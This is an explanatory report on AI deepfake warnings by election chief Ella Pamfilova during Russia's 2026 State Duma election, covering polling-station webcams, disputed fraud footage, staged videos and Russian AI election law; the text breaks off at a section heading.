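# Ella Pamfilova's deepfake warnings in Russia's 2026 State Duma election

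## The election commission, its polling-station cameras and who could watch them

On 17 September 2026, the day before voting began for Russia's State Duma, Central Election Commission chair Ella Pamfilova warned that intruders could use AI to alter the live video from a polling station so that a person in the room would appear to be doing something else. Мамров (2026) reported the warning for the state news site Vesti in *В ЦИК рассказали, как аферисты подменяют трансляции с избирательного участка*. Two days later, she showed an AI-made clip of the rapper Kanye West, an alien and a pensioner with a hippopotamus going to vote, and called it a threat, according to Москва 24's *Элла Памфилова показала дипфейк с Канье Уэстом на голосовании* (2026).

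In 2012, anyone with an internet connection could watch live video from Russian polling stations. By the time Pamfilova gave her two warnings, the public had been without an open webcast for five years.

### The election and the people who run it

The State Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, has 450 seats filled through a mixed voting system. Federal party lists fill 225 seats in proportion to the parties' votes, and the other 225 go to the candidates with the most votes in single-member districts. On 16 June 2026, President Vladimir Putin signed the decree calling the election for 20 September. The next day, the election commission spread the voting over three days, 18 to 20 September, with the 20th remaining the official election day (Harici, *What to know about Russia's upcoming State Duma elections?*, 2026).

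Voting over several days began in Russia with the vote on constitutional amendments, held from 25 June to 1 July 2020. On 21 July the Duma approved, by 344 votes to 51, a bill that let election officials extend a vote over as many as three days. Human rights organisations objected that this gave the authorities more chances to rig results, the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported. Much of the worry is about the nights, when the commission keeps the ballots already cast and most observers have gone home. A camera that runs all night therefore matters more in a three-day election than in a one-day one. In June 2026 members of election commissions in Krasnodar Krai, in the south, raised the worry about the nights in a collective appeal against three-day voting. Pamfilova's deputy, Nikolai Bulaev, replied that the appeal contained no verifiable evidence of falsification, according to Caucasian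 Knot (2026).

The Central Election Commission oversees the regional commissions. Below those are more than 2,500 territorial commissions, which handle complaints, and then the precinct commissions, which run the polling stations and count the paper ballots. The president and the two houses of parliament each appoint five of the central commission's fifteen members. A new commission started work in early 2026, with Pamfilova again as chair and three new members. EPDE's *Russian Election Monitor* (2026), a digest from a European network of observer groups, describes one of the three, Alena Bulgakova, as a key figure in the state-aligned system of election observation. Opposition parties complained that officials had shut their nominees out of lower-level commissions. Yabloko, a liberal party campaigning for peace, had no members on any of Moscow's 127 territorial commissions for the first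 time in 33 years. Exclusion also limits access to the camera footage, because membership of a commission is one of the few ways to get it.

Pamfilova has chaired the commission since March 2016. An engineer by training, she entered the Soviet parliament in 1989 and was minister for social protection under Boris Yeltsin. In 2000 she became the first woman to run for president of Russia, winning about one percent of the vote. She later led the presidential council on human rights and then served as human rights ombudsman. She had a reputation as a reformer when she took over the commission from Vladimir Churov, whom the protesters of 2011 had blamed for electoral fraud.

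Some people in 2026 voted over the internet, using the remote electronic voting system known in Russia by the initials DEG. Верховный Суд Российской Федерации's *Дело № АКПИ26-289* (2026), a Supreme Court ruling on a voter's challenge to the rules, describes the procedure. Voters apply through the state services website no later than three days before voting starts. To vote, they log in to a special portal and confirm a code sent by text message. Software then cuts the link between the voter's name and the ballot, encrypts the vote and writes it to a blockchain, a chain of data blocks in which later alterations should be visible. Officials split the decryption key into parts before the voting and reassemble it afterwards. Each party in the race may send up to three observers to the room of the commission that runs the system, and people with a verified state account can check the chain from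 a home computer.

Online voting leaves little for polling-station cameras to film. In the Парламентская газета interview *Элла Памфилова* (2026), Pamfilova said that more than 48.4 million voters in 33 regions could use the online system, out of about 111 million registered nationwide. Up to 44 percent of the electorate could therefore vote without being filmed by these cameras. She attributed most complaints that the system is opaque to bad-faith speculation, but polling-station video can neither support nor refute those complaints.

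A deepfake is video, image or sound that someone has made or altered with AI so that a person or event appears real. The Kanye West clip is the ordinary kind, a finished file that its maker publishes for others to share. On 17 September, Pamfilova described live substitution, in which an attacker changes the picture in a video stream on its way to the viewer. This is much harder and requires access to the stream. Staged video, a real recording of actors that someone presents as a genuine event, needs no AI.

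Lawmakers had already banned pictures of dead people, fictional characters and AI-generated characters from campaign material for this election. EPDE's digest notes that the ban prevents the Communists from using images of Lenin and Stalin, and the nationalist LDPR from using images of its late founder, Vladimir Zhirinovsky. The Communists challenged the restrictions in the Supreme Court and lost. The ban does not cover video from polling stations.

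### Two cameras in every polling station

The polling-station cameras were a response to amateur footage of apparent fraud in the Duma election of 4 December 2011, in which Putin's party, United Russia, won 238 of the 450 seats. The footage spread widely, and the first mass protests since the fall of the Soviet Union followed, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Putin's answer to polling fraud* recounts. The protesters wanted a recount, but the Kremlin refused and provided webcams instead, The Moscow Times (2013) reported.

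Putin, then prime minister and about to run for president again, proposed web cameras at polling stations in his annual call-in show on 15 December 2011. The same day Alexander Brod, a member of a public oversight group attached to the election commission, supported the idea in TASS's *Expert supports Putin's proposal for web cameras at polling stations*. Brod argued that live pictures on the internet would help to record ballot stuffing (adding ballots that no voter cast) and the expulsion of observers. Putin went further and said that webcasting would "completely remove all falsifications".

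Within days, attackers used a flood of traffic to crash the website where the government wanted the public to discuss the plan, Winning (2011) reported in *Hackers Crash Site Promoting Putin's Election Web Cameras*. A deputy minister remarked that somebody evidently did not want the task done soon. Hostile interest in the camera project thus dates from its start, though this attack hit a discussion site and did not affect any video.

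The government built the network in under three months. *Putin's idea to install webcams at polling stations to cost RUR13 bln* (TASS, 2012) reports that in January 2012 the communications minister, Igor Shchyogolev, put the cost at over 13 billion roubles, and that more than 2,000 teams were installing the equipment. By 1 March he had announced 200,000 cameras, two to a polling station, and more than 90,000 transmission points. *Webcams Ready for Electoral Debut* (von Twickel, 2012) put the cost at $478 million. OSCE/ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, noted a public debate over whether webcams could prevent fraud, "in particular during counting".

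In Russia's presidential election of 4 March 2012, anyone could register on a website, choose a polling station and watch it on camera. The site offered no way to save the video at first, so users wrote a program that did. Global Voices' *Russia* (2012) describes how members of an anonymous image board organised a search for funny moments and found electoral violations as well.

A video from polling station 1402 in Dagestan, in the North Caucasus, showed men feeding ballots into the equipment one after another. Churov did not question the video's authenticity but denied that it showed stuffing. He said commission members had made "a fatal error" by starting to process home voters' ballots before voting ended. He still cancelled the station's result, TASS reported on 5 March.

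### Counting voters on film

Hundreds of such clips came out of the 2012 election. The best short history of what followed is Russian Election Monitor's *No public video broadcast from the polling stations during the September elections* (2021), by a project that follows Russian elections from abroad. According to it, a "somewhat stunned" election management suspended the webcasts for four years. In 2013 the authorities let the regions decide whether to use cameras. Open webcasts returned in 2016 under Pamfilova, who supported them as a way to make elections more transparent.

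During the September 2016 Duma election, a camera in Rostov-on-Don recorded two women trying to screen a colleague from view while she pushed ballots into a box. The clip went viral. The regional commission annulled the station's result, and Pamfilova confirmed that a criminal investigation was open, according to The Moscow Times' *Fraud Caught on Camera* (2016).

Watching live is a poor way to catch this, though, because a polling station is open for twelve hours, almost nothing happens, and there are tens of thousands of them. Russian Election Monitor points out that most discoveries came from people going back over recordings. The commission began to restrict those recordings while the live webcasts were still open to all. In 2012 it had been fairly easy to request a recording from the communications ministry's archive. Before the 2016 election, the commission let each regional commission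 set its own terms for handing recordings over. Before the March 2018 presidential election, it required citizens to name a violation to the regional commission, which was hard to prove without the recording. If the regional commission found no violation, as was usual, the citizen got no recording.

Volunteers recorded the public webcasts automatically. In 2018 they collected video from more than 8,000 polling stations, about a twelfth of the country's 97,000.

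A volunteer played back a day's footage from one station and counted the people who put a ballot in the box, which was simple but very dull work. The tally sheet, the signed record of a station's results, gives the number of ballots the commission reported finding there. If the footage shows 900 voters and the sheet records 1,200 ballots from the same box, 300 ballots have no matching voter. The method works even if the stuffing happened off camera or an official wrote a false number on the sheet.

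In a 2018 report cited by Russian Election Monitor, Golos, then Russia's main independent observer movement, found that officials had inflated turnout by more than 20 percent at half of the stations whose recordings volunteers could review. Only 11 percent had fully followed the vote-counting procedure. These figures should not be generalized to the whole country, because the recordings were unevenly spread. According to Russian Election Monitor's glossary entry *Video surveillance*, the monitoring groups also concentrated on regions where reports of falsification were most frequent.

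According to the same entry, the commission reacted negatively to the observers' findings and took no action. It did respond to clips of people stuffing ballots. TASS reported on 20 March 2018 that the number of stations with cancelled results had risen from five to seven. Two days later, The Moscow Times' *Voting Violations Don't Cast Doubts on Putin's Victory, Election Head Claims* (2018) put the figure at 14, about one station in 7,000. When a clip shows someone stuffing ballots, the commission can dismiss that person and cancel one station's result. The observers' comparison of turnout across thousands of stations raised doubts about the whole count, which may be why the commission was less receptive to it.

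### Lyubertsy, March 2018

The best-known clip of that election came from Lyubertsy, a town on the south-eastern edge of Moscow, where the polling station's camera was streaming to the public site on Sunday 18 March. According to an archived text of *Russian presidential election violations halve compared to 2012*, by the Russian state broadcaster RT, a woman takes a ballot from a table, looks around to see whether anyone is watching and puts it in the box. She does this several times, and some minutes later a second woman joins her.

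The Independent counted three people in the video. DFRLab's *#ElectionWatch* (2018), a survey of the day's footage by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, describes four people in what may be the same incident, but doesn't name the station. Two officials issue ballots and two others stuff them into the box.

DFRLab's checks on the day's clips were modest. Its analysts read the date on the camera's picture and, for several clips, ran a reverse image search to see whether the video had appeared online before. A competent forger could pass both tests by adding a date to the frame and making a new fake, which would have no earlier copies online. The election officials' response settled the matter. The regional commission invalidated the Lyubertsy results the same Sunday, and the central commission's press service confirmed to TASS that ballots had been stuffed and the results were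 invalid. In the case DFRLab describes, the suburban commission acknowledged the violation within hours, dismissed those involved and voided the votes in that box.

Neither RT, TASS nor DFRLab mentions any official calling the footage fake. Such a claim would have been hard to defend, because the footage had been streamed on the government's own site, where many people could have watched or recorded it, and the authorities had their own recording to compare with the clip. Pamfilova treated the cameras as a reliable backup in 2018. She gave most of the credit for quick detection in that election to observers in the room, but added that without them the cameras "would have registered that anyway" and the commission would only have reacted later.

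### The end of the open webcasts

In 2019 the authorities added a captcha, a test meant to block automated programs, to the public site. Citizens could now request recordings only from the station where they were registered to vote. Activists got past the captcha and kept recording.

Until 2021 the election commission ran two websites. Commissions, parties and candidates used the service portal, where they could watch live and work with stored recordings. Everyone else used the public portal, which carried only live pictures. On 14 July 2021 the commission decided not to run the public portal for that September's Duma election. The Moscow Times' *Voting Monitor Slams Russia's Election Livestream Restrictions* (2021) reported the decision the next day, along with accusations that officials were preparing to hide fraud. Grigory Melkonyants, the co-chair of Golos, said the decision suggested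 that the commissions had something to hide from society.

Yabloko sued, arguing in a press release of 19 July that the decision was unlawful and would hamper observation (Yabloko, 2021). Four days later, Yabloko's *The Supreme Court* (2021) reported the outcome, which was that a challenge of this kind had to go to the Constitutional Court. In an open letter to Putin of 12 August, Golos (2021) agreed "absolutely" with his 2011 statement that cameras could make elections more credible, and asked him to restore citizens' access to both the live pictures and the recordings.

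The webcasts stayed closed, but videos of apparent ballot stuffing still appeared. RFE/RL collected some from the first day of voting in September 2021. In one, from station 475 in Bryansk region, a person with a jacket over their head seems to put at least a dozen ballots into a box. One analyst called the number of such clips "really shocking", but RFE/RL noted that nobody could independently verify the claims of those who posted them. In 2018 a sceptic could have looked for a second copy of the same webcast, but by 2021 the only official footage was on a portal that the sceptic could not open.

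### The 2026 system

*Более 88 тысяч помещений оснастят камерами в единый день голосования* (2026), in the parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета, reports the plan for 2026 that Pamfilova set out on 20 July. More than 88,000 rooms of precinct and territorial commissions, in every region, were to be equipped for video surveillance or recording. The video would go to the service portal, to screens in the commission's information centre in Moscow and to public observation centres in the regions. The commission keeps the recordings for at least a year after it publishes the results.

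On the evening of 17 September, Pamfilova switched on the video wall for the election and said that every polling station had a system of "video surveillance and video recording". But РИА Новости's *Памфилова запустила видеостену для трансляции с избирательных участков* (2026) adds, from the commission's earlier statements, that video surveillance would cover more than 43,000 commissions, about half of the 88,000 rooms. It does not explain the difference. Most likely, the smaller number transmitted live and the rest had a recorder on the premises. If so, roughly half of the rooms had no live picture that anyone could replace.

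In Sverdlovsk region, in the Urals, the telecoms company Rostelecom connected nearly 3,000 cameras into a single network, according to АПИ-Урал's *Видеонаблюдение «Ростелекома» связало в единую систему участки для голосования в Свердловской области*.

As for who could watch, the 2021 rules set the pattern. Voting members of a precinct commission could see their own station, parties and candidates had partial access, and observers from the Public Chamber, a consultative body that Russian Election Monitor calls state-controlled, could see everything. Reports from September 2026 fill in the picture:

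- The commission had its information centre and video wall in Moscow.
- United Russia had access to the commission's video at its federal situation centre, where lawyers were on duty, and the centre kept in touch with others in all 89 regions that Russia counts as its own (a number that includes occupied parts of Ukraine), according to РАПСИ's *Единая Россия" запустила ситуационный центр по наблюдению за выборами* (2026). The party also promised more than 100,000 observers on the ground.
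- Smaller parties had some access too. Lev Zakirov, who leads the New People party in the region around Moscow, told Толстикова (2026), in *Камеры доступны круглосуточно*, that deputies and representatives of factions in the regional parliament could follow the voting on camera around the clock.
- Regional observation centres received the pictures, which gave the public observers working there a view of them.
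- Members of the public could go to the Public Chamber's situation centre. Alexei Peskov, who helped to run it, said in РАПСИ's *Видеостена, горячая линия и мониторинг фейков* (2026) that anyone who wished could watch live pictures from precinct commissions on the video wall there.

That last entry qualifies the usual statement that the public had no access. In September 2026, a citizen could see live pictures from polling stations by going to the Public Chamber in person. Peskov did not say whether visitors could choose the station, film the screen or rewatch footage later. These details matter for the kind of work volunteers did in 2018, since nobody can check a day's turnout at a station in Dagestan from a wall of changing pictures.

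The host, Peskov, is executive director of the Association of Independent Public Monitoring. EPDE's June digest still listed Bulgakova, the new member of the election commission, in that post. EPDE reports that many regard the association as independent in name only and see its job as sending out thousands of loyal observers who find no violations. People who trust neither the commission nor its partners gain little from being allowed to look at their screen.

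### Security, or less scrutiny

Pamfilova explained the closed portal when she gave the July figures. She said that times were difficult and that the commission had managed to "secure" the video in time by moving it to a special portal. The move, she said, had let the commission avoid many provocations and reduce the attention that "our enemies" paid to polling stations.

The security concern has some merit. Russia was at war, and Mamrov's report mentions shelling of commission premises among the threats Pamfilova had listed. Live public video of tens of thousands of rooms, showing how many people are in each, could help someone choose a target or time a stunt.

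Security is a much weaker explanation for why the public lost the webcasts. The commission closed the public portal in July 2021, seven months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the war can at most explain why it stayed closed. The danger she described also comes mainly from live pictures. Recordings released a month after the vote would not show an attacker who is in the building now, and they would give volunteers nearly everything they need. They would still show officials' faces and the layout of the rooms, which the commission might prefer to keep private. But the commission had been restricting access to recordings since 2016, when anyone could still watch live. That is hard to reconcile with a concern for security on the day, and it fits the critics' explanation better.

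The critics also see the change to the cameras as part of a longer series. Meduza (2026), a Russian news outlet working in exile, interviewed a veteran researcher of Russian elections, whose name it withheld for that person's safety. The researcher listed the loss of the public video feeds, the spread of multiday voting and the abolition of commission members with an advisory vote, a role that had let people turn up at a polling station without alerting the local administration well in advance. Each change meant that fewer outsiders could see what was going on. Parties, candidates and public observers still had access, as officials would point out, and that access may be very useful to a party with the staff to use it. But organisations that the state registers, funds or can punish still choose what to publish.

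Golos had been the main exception. It trained observers and ran an online map of violations, which held more than 2,400 reports by early evening in Moscow on election day in 2018. Golos was not always hostile to Pamfilova, and that night it said that cooperation between her commission and independent observers had "improved significantly". In August 2021, days after the open letter to Putin, the justice ministry put Golos on its register of "foreign agents". Police arrested Melkonyants in August 2023, and in May 2025 a Moscow court sentenced him to five years in prison for organising the work of an "undesirable" organisation. He denied the charge, which rested on alleged ties between Golos and a European network of election monitors.

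Golos, the movement that had published the voter counts of 2018, shut down in July 2025, before the 2026 election. Its old reports are still on its site (Golos, 2016), under a banner stating that nobody has maintained the pages since 8 July 2025 and advising readers who are in Russia, or plan to go there, not to repost them.

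## Faked and disputed voting footage before September 2026

On 17 September 2026 Pamfilova presented live substitution as the next stage of a problem already known to the Central Election Commission. She said the commission had recorded cases at previous elections of people using AI to swap images and falsify video. Степунин (2026) relayed the remark from TASS for parliament's newspaper in *Памфилова предупредила о подмене трансляций с участков с помощью ИИ*, and Mamrov gave the same account for Vesti. Neither names a specific election, region, polling station or clip.

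### The earlier fakes Pamfilova mentioned

The commission's earlier statements are no more specific and describe no actual case of a deepfake. Its secretary, Natalya Budarina, told a congress of election observers in Moscow in November 2025 that attackers were flooding the commission's websites with traffic. She also complained of "bureaucratic terrorism", meaning masses of complaints about violations that had not happened. www1.ru's *Увеличение числа дипфейков перед выборами в Госдуму в 2026 году* (2025) reports that she said deepfakes were spreading too. www1.ru's *Presidential Administration Names AI as Key Challenge During State Duma Elections* (2026) reports that Pamfilova had called the use of neural networks in campaigning a "growing challenge" and said that deepfakes were getting harder to tell from authentic recordings.

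Shortly before the campaign, Ильиных (2026), a legal scholar in Khabarovsk, wrote in *Предвыборная агитация и искусственный интеллект* that the commission had given no statistics on AI in campaigning. The commission was monitoring the internet for fakes and deepfakes but had not reported any results.

No documented case supports Pamfilova's claim. There is no date, no description of a clip, no named person who exposed one and no analysis showing that AI was involved. The commission may have examples in its files, but it is hard to see why it would not have shown an old one. Republishing an already exposed fake with a label does little harm, and Pamfilova was willing to show the Kanye West clip on 19 September.

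Диалог Регионы (2026), a state-backed organisation that monitors Russian media and social networks for false information, provides some indirect evidence. Its slides, *Опыт противодействия АНО «Диалог Регионы» генеративному контенту*, list 24 deepfakes in 2023, 84 in 2024 and 627 in 2025. The organisation found four deepfakes on all subjects in the first three months of 2024, when Russia held its last national election before 2026. Either very few people faked voting footage with AI in that election or the monitors missed most of it. They found 178 deepfakes in July to September 2025, a period that includes that year's regional elections.

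Dialog Regions doesn't say how many of these deepfakes concerned elections. The one example on its slides is a fake resident of Kursk criticising the authorities on the state news channel Rossiya 24. In 2025, 81 percent of the deepfakes were made by swapping a face, matching lip movements to new words, or both. Another 17 percent came from diffusion models, which can generate a scene from a written description without any original video. The organisation saw none of those in 2024. A face swap can frame a particular person for stuffing ballots, but the faker still needs a video of somebody doing it, whereas a diffusion model can invent the whole scene. If the commission did encounter AI-made scenes of that sort, it was most likely during the regional elections of September 2025.

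### Four kinds of false or disputed footage

People call a clip "fake" for quite different reasons, and a test that exposes one sort of fake can be useless against another.

Ilinykh describes AI-made videos that circulated during the September 2025 elections. They showed Oleg Nikolaev, the governor of Chuvashia, a republic on the Volga, and members of his team walking out to music with unnaturally large animals behind them. In September 2026, St Petersburg's election commission made a joke deepfake of its own chair as a demonstration, which Ананьева (2026) reported for Vesti in *Памфилова рассказала о шуточном дипфейке с главой избиркома Петербурга*. Viewers were unlikely to mistake either example for a real recording. Ilinykh suspects that most AI campaign material goes unnoticed because viewers can't identify it or nobody bothers to complain. That makes the known cases a poor sample, since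 absurd clips are the easiest to spot.

**Staged videos.** The best-documented Russian example is a video that Pamfilova's own commission aired during the September 2021 Duma election to discredit people who reported fraud. It appeared to show police raiding a "troll farm" in a Moscow flat, where young people were producing false reports of electoral violations. A young man with a shaking voice told the officers that he and the others were "working on commission". The camera panned across election materials with pictures of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny. RFE/RL's *Fake About Fakes* called the video "apparently falsified". Nothing in the scene, as RFE/RL described it, would have needed AI.

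Days earlier, on 14 September 2021, Rossiya 24 had predicted that Golos and OSCE/ODIHR would stage provocations at polling stations. Golos complained that Rossiya 24's evidence was two "obviously sham" videos, which anonymous Telegram channels had posted on 13 and 14 September. A third, similar video appeared on the 15th. Golos had an interest in rejecting the videos, but Rossiya 24 was relying on anonymous posts that were at most a day old.

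The practice goes back to at least 2012, when the television channel NTV showed a man handing out banknotes to people at a rally for fair elections. EU vs Disinfo, the European Union's project on pro-Kremlin disinformation, points out that the channel never explained why people would take the money in front of a visible camera. Software that looks for traces of AI will correctly find none in a staged video, because the camera really did record the scene. To catch one, a checker has to ask who the people are, where they were filmed and why.

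On 12 October 2020, three weeks before the US presidential election, a YouTube account posted clips that it claimed showed Democrats "caught on camera stuffing ballot boxes". First Draft, an organisation that investigated misinformation, traced the original videos and found that all of them came from Russia, ProPublica reported. Finding an earlier copy is enough to expose genuine footage with a false caption, and DFRLab used reverse image searches to look for such copies in 2018.

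Clean Russian examples of **genuine footage that officials call fake** are hard to find, though this kind matters most to people who film fraud. The nearest is a 2012 statement by the Investigative Committee, Russia's main criminal investigation agency, announcing a preliminary check on videos of alleged violations that bore the date of the presidential election, 4 March 2012. The statement's heading called the clips "edited", but according to the text below it, investigators had still to establish where the videos came from, which rooms they showed and who was in them. The statement therefore shows that officials applied the label before doing the work that could justify it, but not whether the clips were genuine.

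The clearest case of a real image being called fake involved neither a polling station nor an official. In August 2024 Donald Trump, then a candidate for the US presidency, claimed that AI had produced the crowd in a photograph of Kamala Harris's rally near Detroit. News photographers and people in the audience had recorded the same crowd from other positions, which disproved the claim.

Russian officials have more often accepted a clip or argued about its meaning than called it fake. After the Rostov video of 2016, the head of the regional commission, Sergei Yusov, said there was "every reason to believe" that somebody had tampered with the vote, according to The Moscow Times. In 2020 the footage came from a state channel, Mordovian Public Television, so an official who called it fake would have had to accuse the channel. Its 29 June report on the constitutional amendments vote showed station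 568 in Saransk, where an observer said all was "very good". Ten seconds in, while the correspondent talked about the fairness of the process, a hand in a blue glove pushed several ballots into a sealed box, RFE/RL reported.

Some genuine clips also show nothing wrong. The Moscow Times' *Video of Ballot Feeding Elicits Fraud Accusations* describes a minute of footage from station 730 in northern Moscow, in which a woman slides one ballot after another into an electronic ballot box. An opposition movement posted it as evidence of falsification, but election officials and independent monitors both said it showed nothing illegal. The official denial is believable because the monitors agreed with it, and such confirmation was much easier to get while Russia still had independent monitors.

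### Cases abroad

On 24 October 2024, twelve days before the US presidential election, a video appeared on X that seemed to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, opening postal ballots, tearing up the ones for Trump and keeping the ones for Harris. It had been staged with simple props, including printed envelopes. The county's election board saw that the envelopes were not its own and announced the same day that the video was fake. A day later, the FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that Russian actors had manufactured and amplified it.

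In a second video, which appeared on 31 October, a man says he recently arrived from Haiti, shows several driving licences from the state of Georgia and says he is voting for Harris in more than one county. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, called it false that day. The same three agencies attributed it to Russian influence actors on 1 November.

The Bucks County and Georgia videos were both staged, and neither joint statement mentioned AI. Officials exposed each video in about a day, which is quick, though a clip can reach a great many people in that time. It helped that other people could check the officials' objections. Bucks County voters could compare the envelopes on screen with the real ones they had at home, and reporters could look for the Georgia licence holders on the electoral roll.

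The method appeared again in Germany before the parliamentary election of 23 February 2025. Some videos seemed to show Leipzig ballot papers without the far-right party AfD, and another seemed to show someone shredding AfD votes in Hamburg. Local officials said the videos were fake. The interior ministry linked them to Storm-1516, researchers' name for a Russian operation that they had also connected with the Bucks County video. The story was well chosen, because voters who already suspected the authorities of cheating the AfD would expect them to deny it.

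AI's role was clearer in Ireland's presidential election of October 2025. Three days before the vote, a deepfake of a news bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, falsely showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. The video could have kept her supporters at home, though it showed no ballots or polling stations. Connolly won. CETaS, a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, lists attempts to reduce turnout, financial scams and more sophisticated disinformation among the main misuses of AI in the elections of 2025. It adds that the conduct of some political parties made matters worse.

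The documented cases from the American campaigns of 2026 are also about politicians. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake election advertising laws vary state by state* mentions deepfakes that show the Republican congressman Thomas Massie in a three-way relationship with two Democratic congresswomen. It also mentions AI-made videos in which Spencer Pratt saves Los Angeles as Batman.

The cases that did the most to establish fake voting footage as a threat used actors, because it is easy to hire someone to tear up a ballot on camera. AI is the obvious tool when a fake needs a particular person, as when Catherine Connolly appeared to announce her own withdrawal. AI may be replacing actors as well, now that models can produce a whole scene from a sentence. The absence of good examples from before September 2026 doesn't prove that nobody had tried this.

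Russian politicians instead described Russia as the target. In July 2026 Vladimir Dzhabarov, who heads a commission on state sovereignty in the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, said that Russia's opponents had spent two years testing new ways to interfere in other countries' elections, including those of Moldova and Armenia. He said in Гончарук's *В Совфеде рассказали о попытках Запада вмешаться в выборы с помощью ИИ* (2026), an article in the government newspaper Российская газета, that extremists were moving to more complex methods, including AI. He still expected the main effort to come from "foreign agents, extremists and other traitors". In May he had said that hostile actors were recruiting AI specialists, but he did not offer a clip either.

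### What Russian law covered by the summer of 2026

Russian law on AI in elections grew out of disputes about campaign posters and advertisements. A false video of ballot stuffing fits it badly.

On 25 June 2024 the plenum of Russia's Supreme Court, the full assembly of its judges, issued guidance on offences against the rules for election information. As Ilinykh summarises it, courts should penalise campaign material made to mislead by passing off unreliable images, sound or video, including computer-generated material, as genuine. The penalty comes under article 5.12 of the code of administrative offences, so the punishment is a fine, not prison.

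The first court case over AI campaign material came a year later, over a leaflet from the Communist Party's branch in Chelyabinsk region, in the Urals. The branch had used a neural network to generate a picture of people in a Soviet style. On 22 August 2025 the regional election commission declared the leaflet illegal, because the law let a party show only its own candidates and forbade pictures of minors. The party challenged the decision in the regional court and won. The judges reasoned that the rule protects real, identifiable people and that nobody could identify the people in the picture. The regional prosecutor's office supported the party. An appeal court reversed the ruling, holding that the leaflet broke the rule simply because it showed people, whom the court described as "attractive" and in a style close to many voters.

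Ilinykh thinks the appeal court stretched the law. He also doubts anyone could fine the party under the 2024 guidance, because the Communists had said from the start that a neural network made the picture and so had not passed it off as anything else. His article mentions a bill, then before the Duma, that would have allowed AI-made images of people in Duma campaigns if parties labelled them. The government had given the bill a negative opinion, and Ilinykh predicted it would not pass in that form.

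The Duma passed a stricter rule on 21 April 2026, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Parliament Restricts Use of AI Avatars in Election Campaigns* (2026), and Putin signed it on 2 May. Campaign material may now contain a person's AI-made image or voice only if that person is an adult Russian citizen who has agreed in writing. Candidates may use digital versions of themselves, and parties may use those of their candidates. The rule bans AI-made versions of dead people and fictional characters in the September election because they cannot give written consent.

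Labelling was a separate fight, and the voting took place before any duty to label existed:

- A bill to make labels compulsory on AI-made video, number 1069302-8, was before the Duma from 14 November 2025. The Duma rejected it on 10 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation.
- Four weeks later the Duma passed a general law on AI in two days, as Meduza's *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) reported. Putin's signature followed, and the text appeared on the official legal portal on Sunday 26 July (Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026)). Under this law, Federal Law 243-FZ, sites with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must give people the means to label AI content, but using the label is voluntary. The law firm behind sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) notes that the labelling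 rules start on 1 March 2027 and that the authorities had not yet set any specific penalties.
- In August a working group drafted amendments that could oblige users to label AI-made images, sound and video, according to CNews (2026), a Russian technology news site, in *Российских пользователей обяжут маркировать материалы, созданные нейросетями*. The same day, Москва 24's *В Госдуму внесли проект о маркировке ИИ-контента* (2026) reported a labelling bill as already submitted to the Duma and described the duty as falling on companies that provide access to AI models. The two accounts differ on who would have to do the labelling. On either account it was still a proposal.

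The May law covers campaign material, which under Russian law means calls to vote for or against someone, or information that favours or harms a candidate or party. An anonymous clip of a woman stuffing a ballot box need not mention a candidate, so prosecutors would more naturally turn to the rules on false information. Since 2019, Russian law has allowed fines for knowingly spreading false information of public importance if it threatens public order or safety. Federal Law 43-FZ, in force since 9 March 2021, amended the law on information and two election laws, as Чеботарев (2021) set out in a student conference paper, *Правовое регулирование агитационной кампании в рамках избирательного процесса в России*. The 2021 law gave election commissions a way to have the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, block unlawful campaign material online.

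Rules against false information apply to a clip regardless of how it was made, which is sensible because few of the known fakes involved AI. Their weakness is that the authorities decide what is false, and they could reject a volunteer's genuine recording of fraud.

### The forecast in Парламентская газета

*Противники России планируют сорвать голосование-2026* (2026), by Nikita Vyatchanin, appeared in parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета, at 12:01 on 17 September, about an hour before the first reports of Pamfilova's warning. Vyatchanin wrote that the "main innovation" of those who wanted to disrupt the Duma election was the use of AI to create deepfakes about voting violations. Provocateurs once had to go to polling stations in person, he wrote, but could now get the same effect with technology. He said they targeted particular regions and even districts, and that the videos would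 reach voters' phones through messaging apps.

This was a reasonable forecast. The tools had improved greatly, Dialog Regions' count had risen more than sevenfold in a year, and a fake violation takes little effort to make. But Vyatchanin's evidence is much weaker than his conclusion. He attributes the judgement about deepfakes to unnamed experts and cites no deepfake of a polling station. His only concrete example is of complaints that AI makes it possible to submit in bulk, which he says turn out on inspection to contain footage from the distant past, unrelated to current campaigns. AI may help write such complaints, but the footage in them is old and falsely captioned rather than AI-generated.

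Vyatchanin says the commission can answer such complaints because polling-station video now goes to the protected service portal. This lets the commission compare a suspicious clip with its own recording of the same room, but it doesn't help a voter who receives the clip on a phone.

Others had already made similar forecasts. Alexander Kharichev, who runs a department of the presidential administration that monitors social trends, had said in May that this would be the first Duma campaign with AI in active use and that the risk of misleading material was growing. On 10 September the regional news agency Татар-информ published *Эксперт назвал дипфейки главной угрозой для выборов в сентябре* (2026), in which an expert called deepfakes the main threat to the "openness and legitimacy" of the vote. Vyatchanin used almost the same phrase a week later. When Stepunin wrote up Pamfilova's warning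 that afternoon, he closed with the newspaper's forecast as background, so readers saw two official-sounding statements that seemed to confirm each other, although neither was based on a published case.

Vyatchanin also quoted Alexei Mukhin, a political scientist, who expected Russia's opponents to concentrate on calling the elections fake and refusing to recognise the results, rather than on disrupting the vote. Mukhin said that attempts to create an illusion of mass violations were failing year after year. The Foreign Intelligence Service had made a similar accusation on 31 August, saying that European governments had told the exiled opposition to spread the idea before the vote that it was illegitimate.

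## What Pamfilova said on 17 and 19 September 2026

Pamfilova gave her first warning while reporting on the election system's readiness for the vote. According to Zvezda, the defence ministry's television channel, she said it was fully ready. The fullest version of her remarks on AI is in Stepunin's article, which relays TASS. Mamrov and the news site Lenta.ru, which took its quotation from NEWS.ru, print almost the same words, so there is little doubt about what she said.

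Pamfilova mentioned fakes at earlier elections and said the problem was now "reaching a completely new level" because people could swap the picture "online", meaning in real time. If there were an "unauthorised intrusion", she said, AI could take a person standing at a polling station doing one thing and show them "doing something completely different".

### Four claims in one warning

Those few words contain four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

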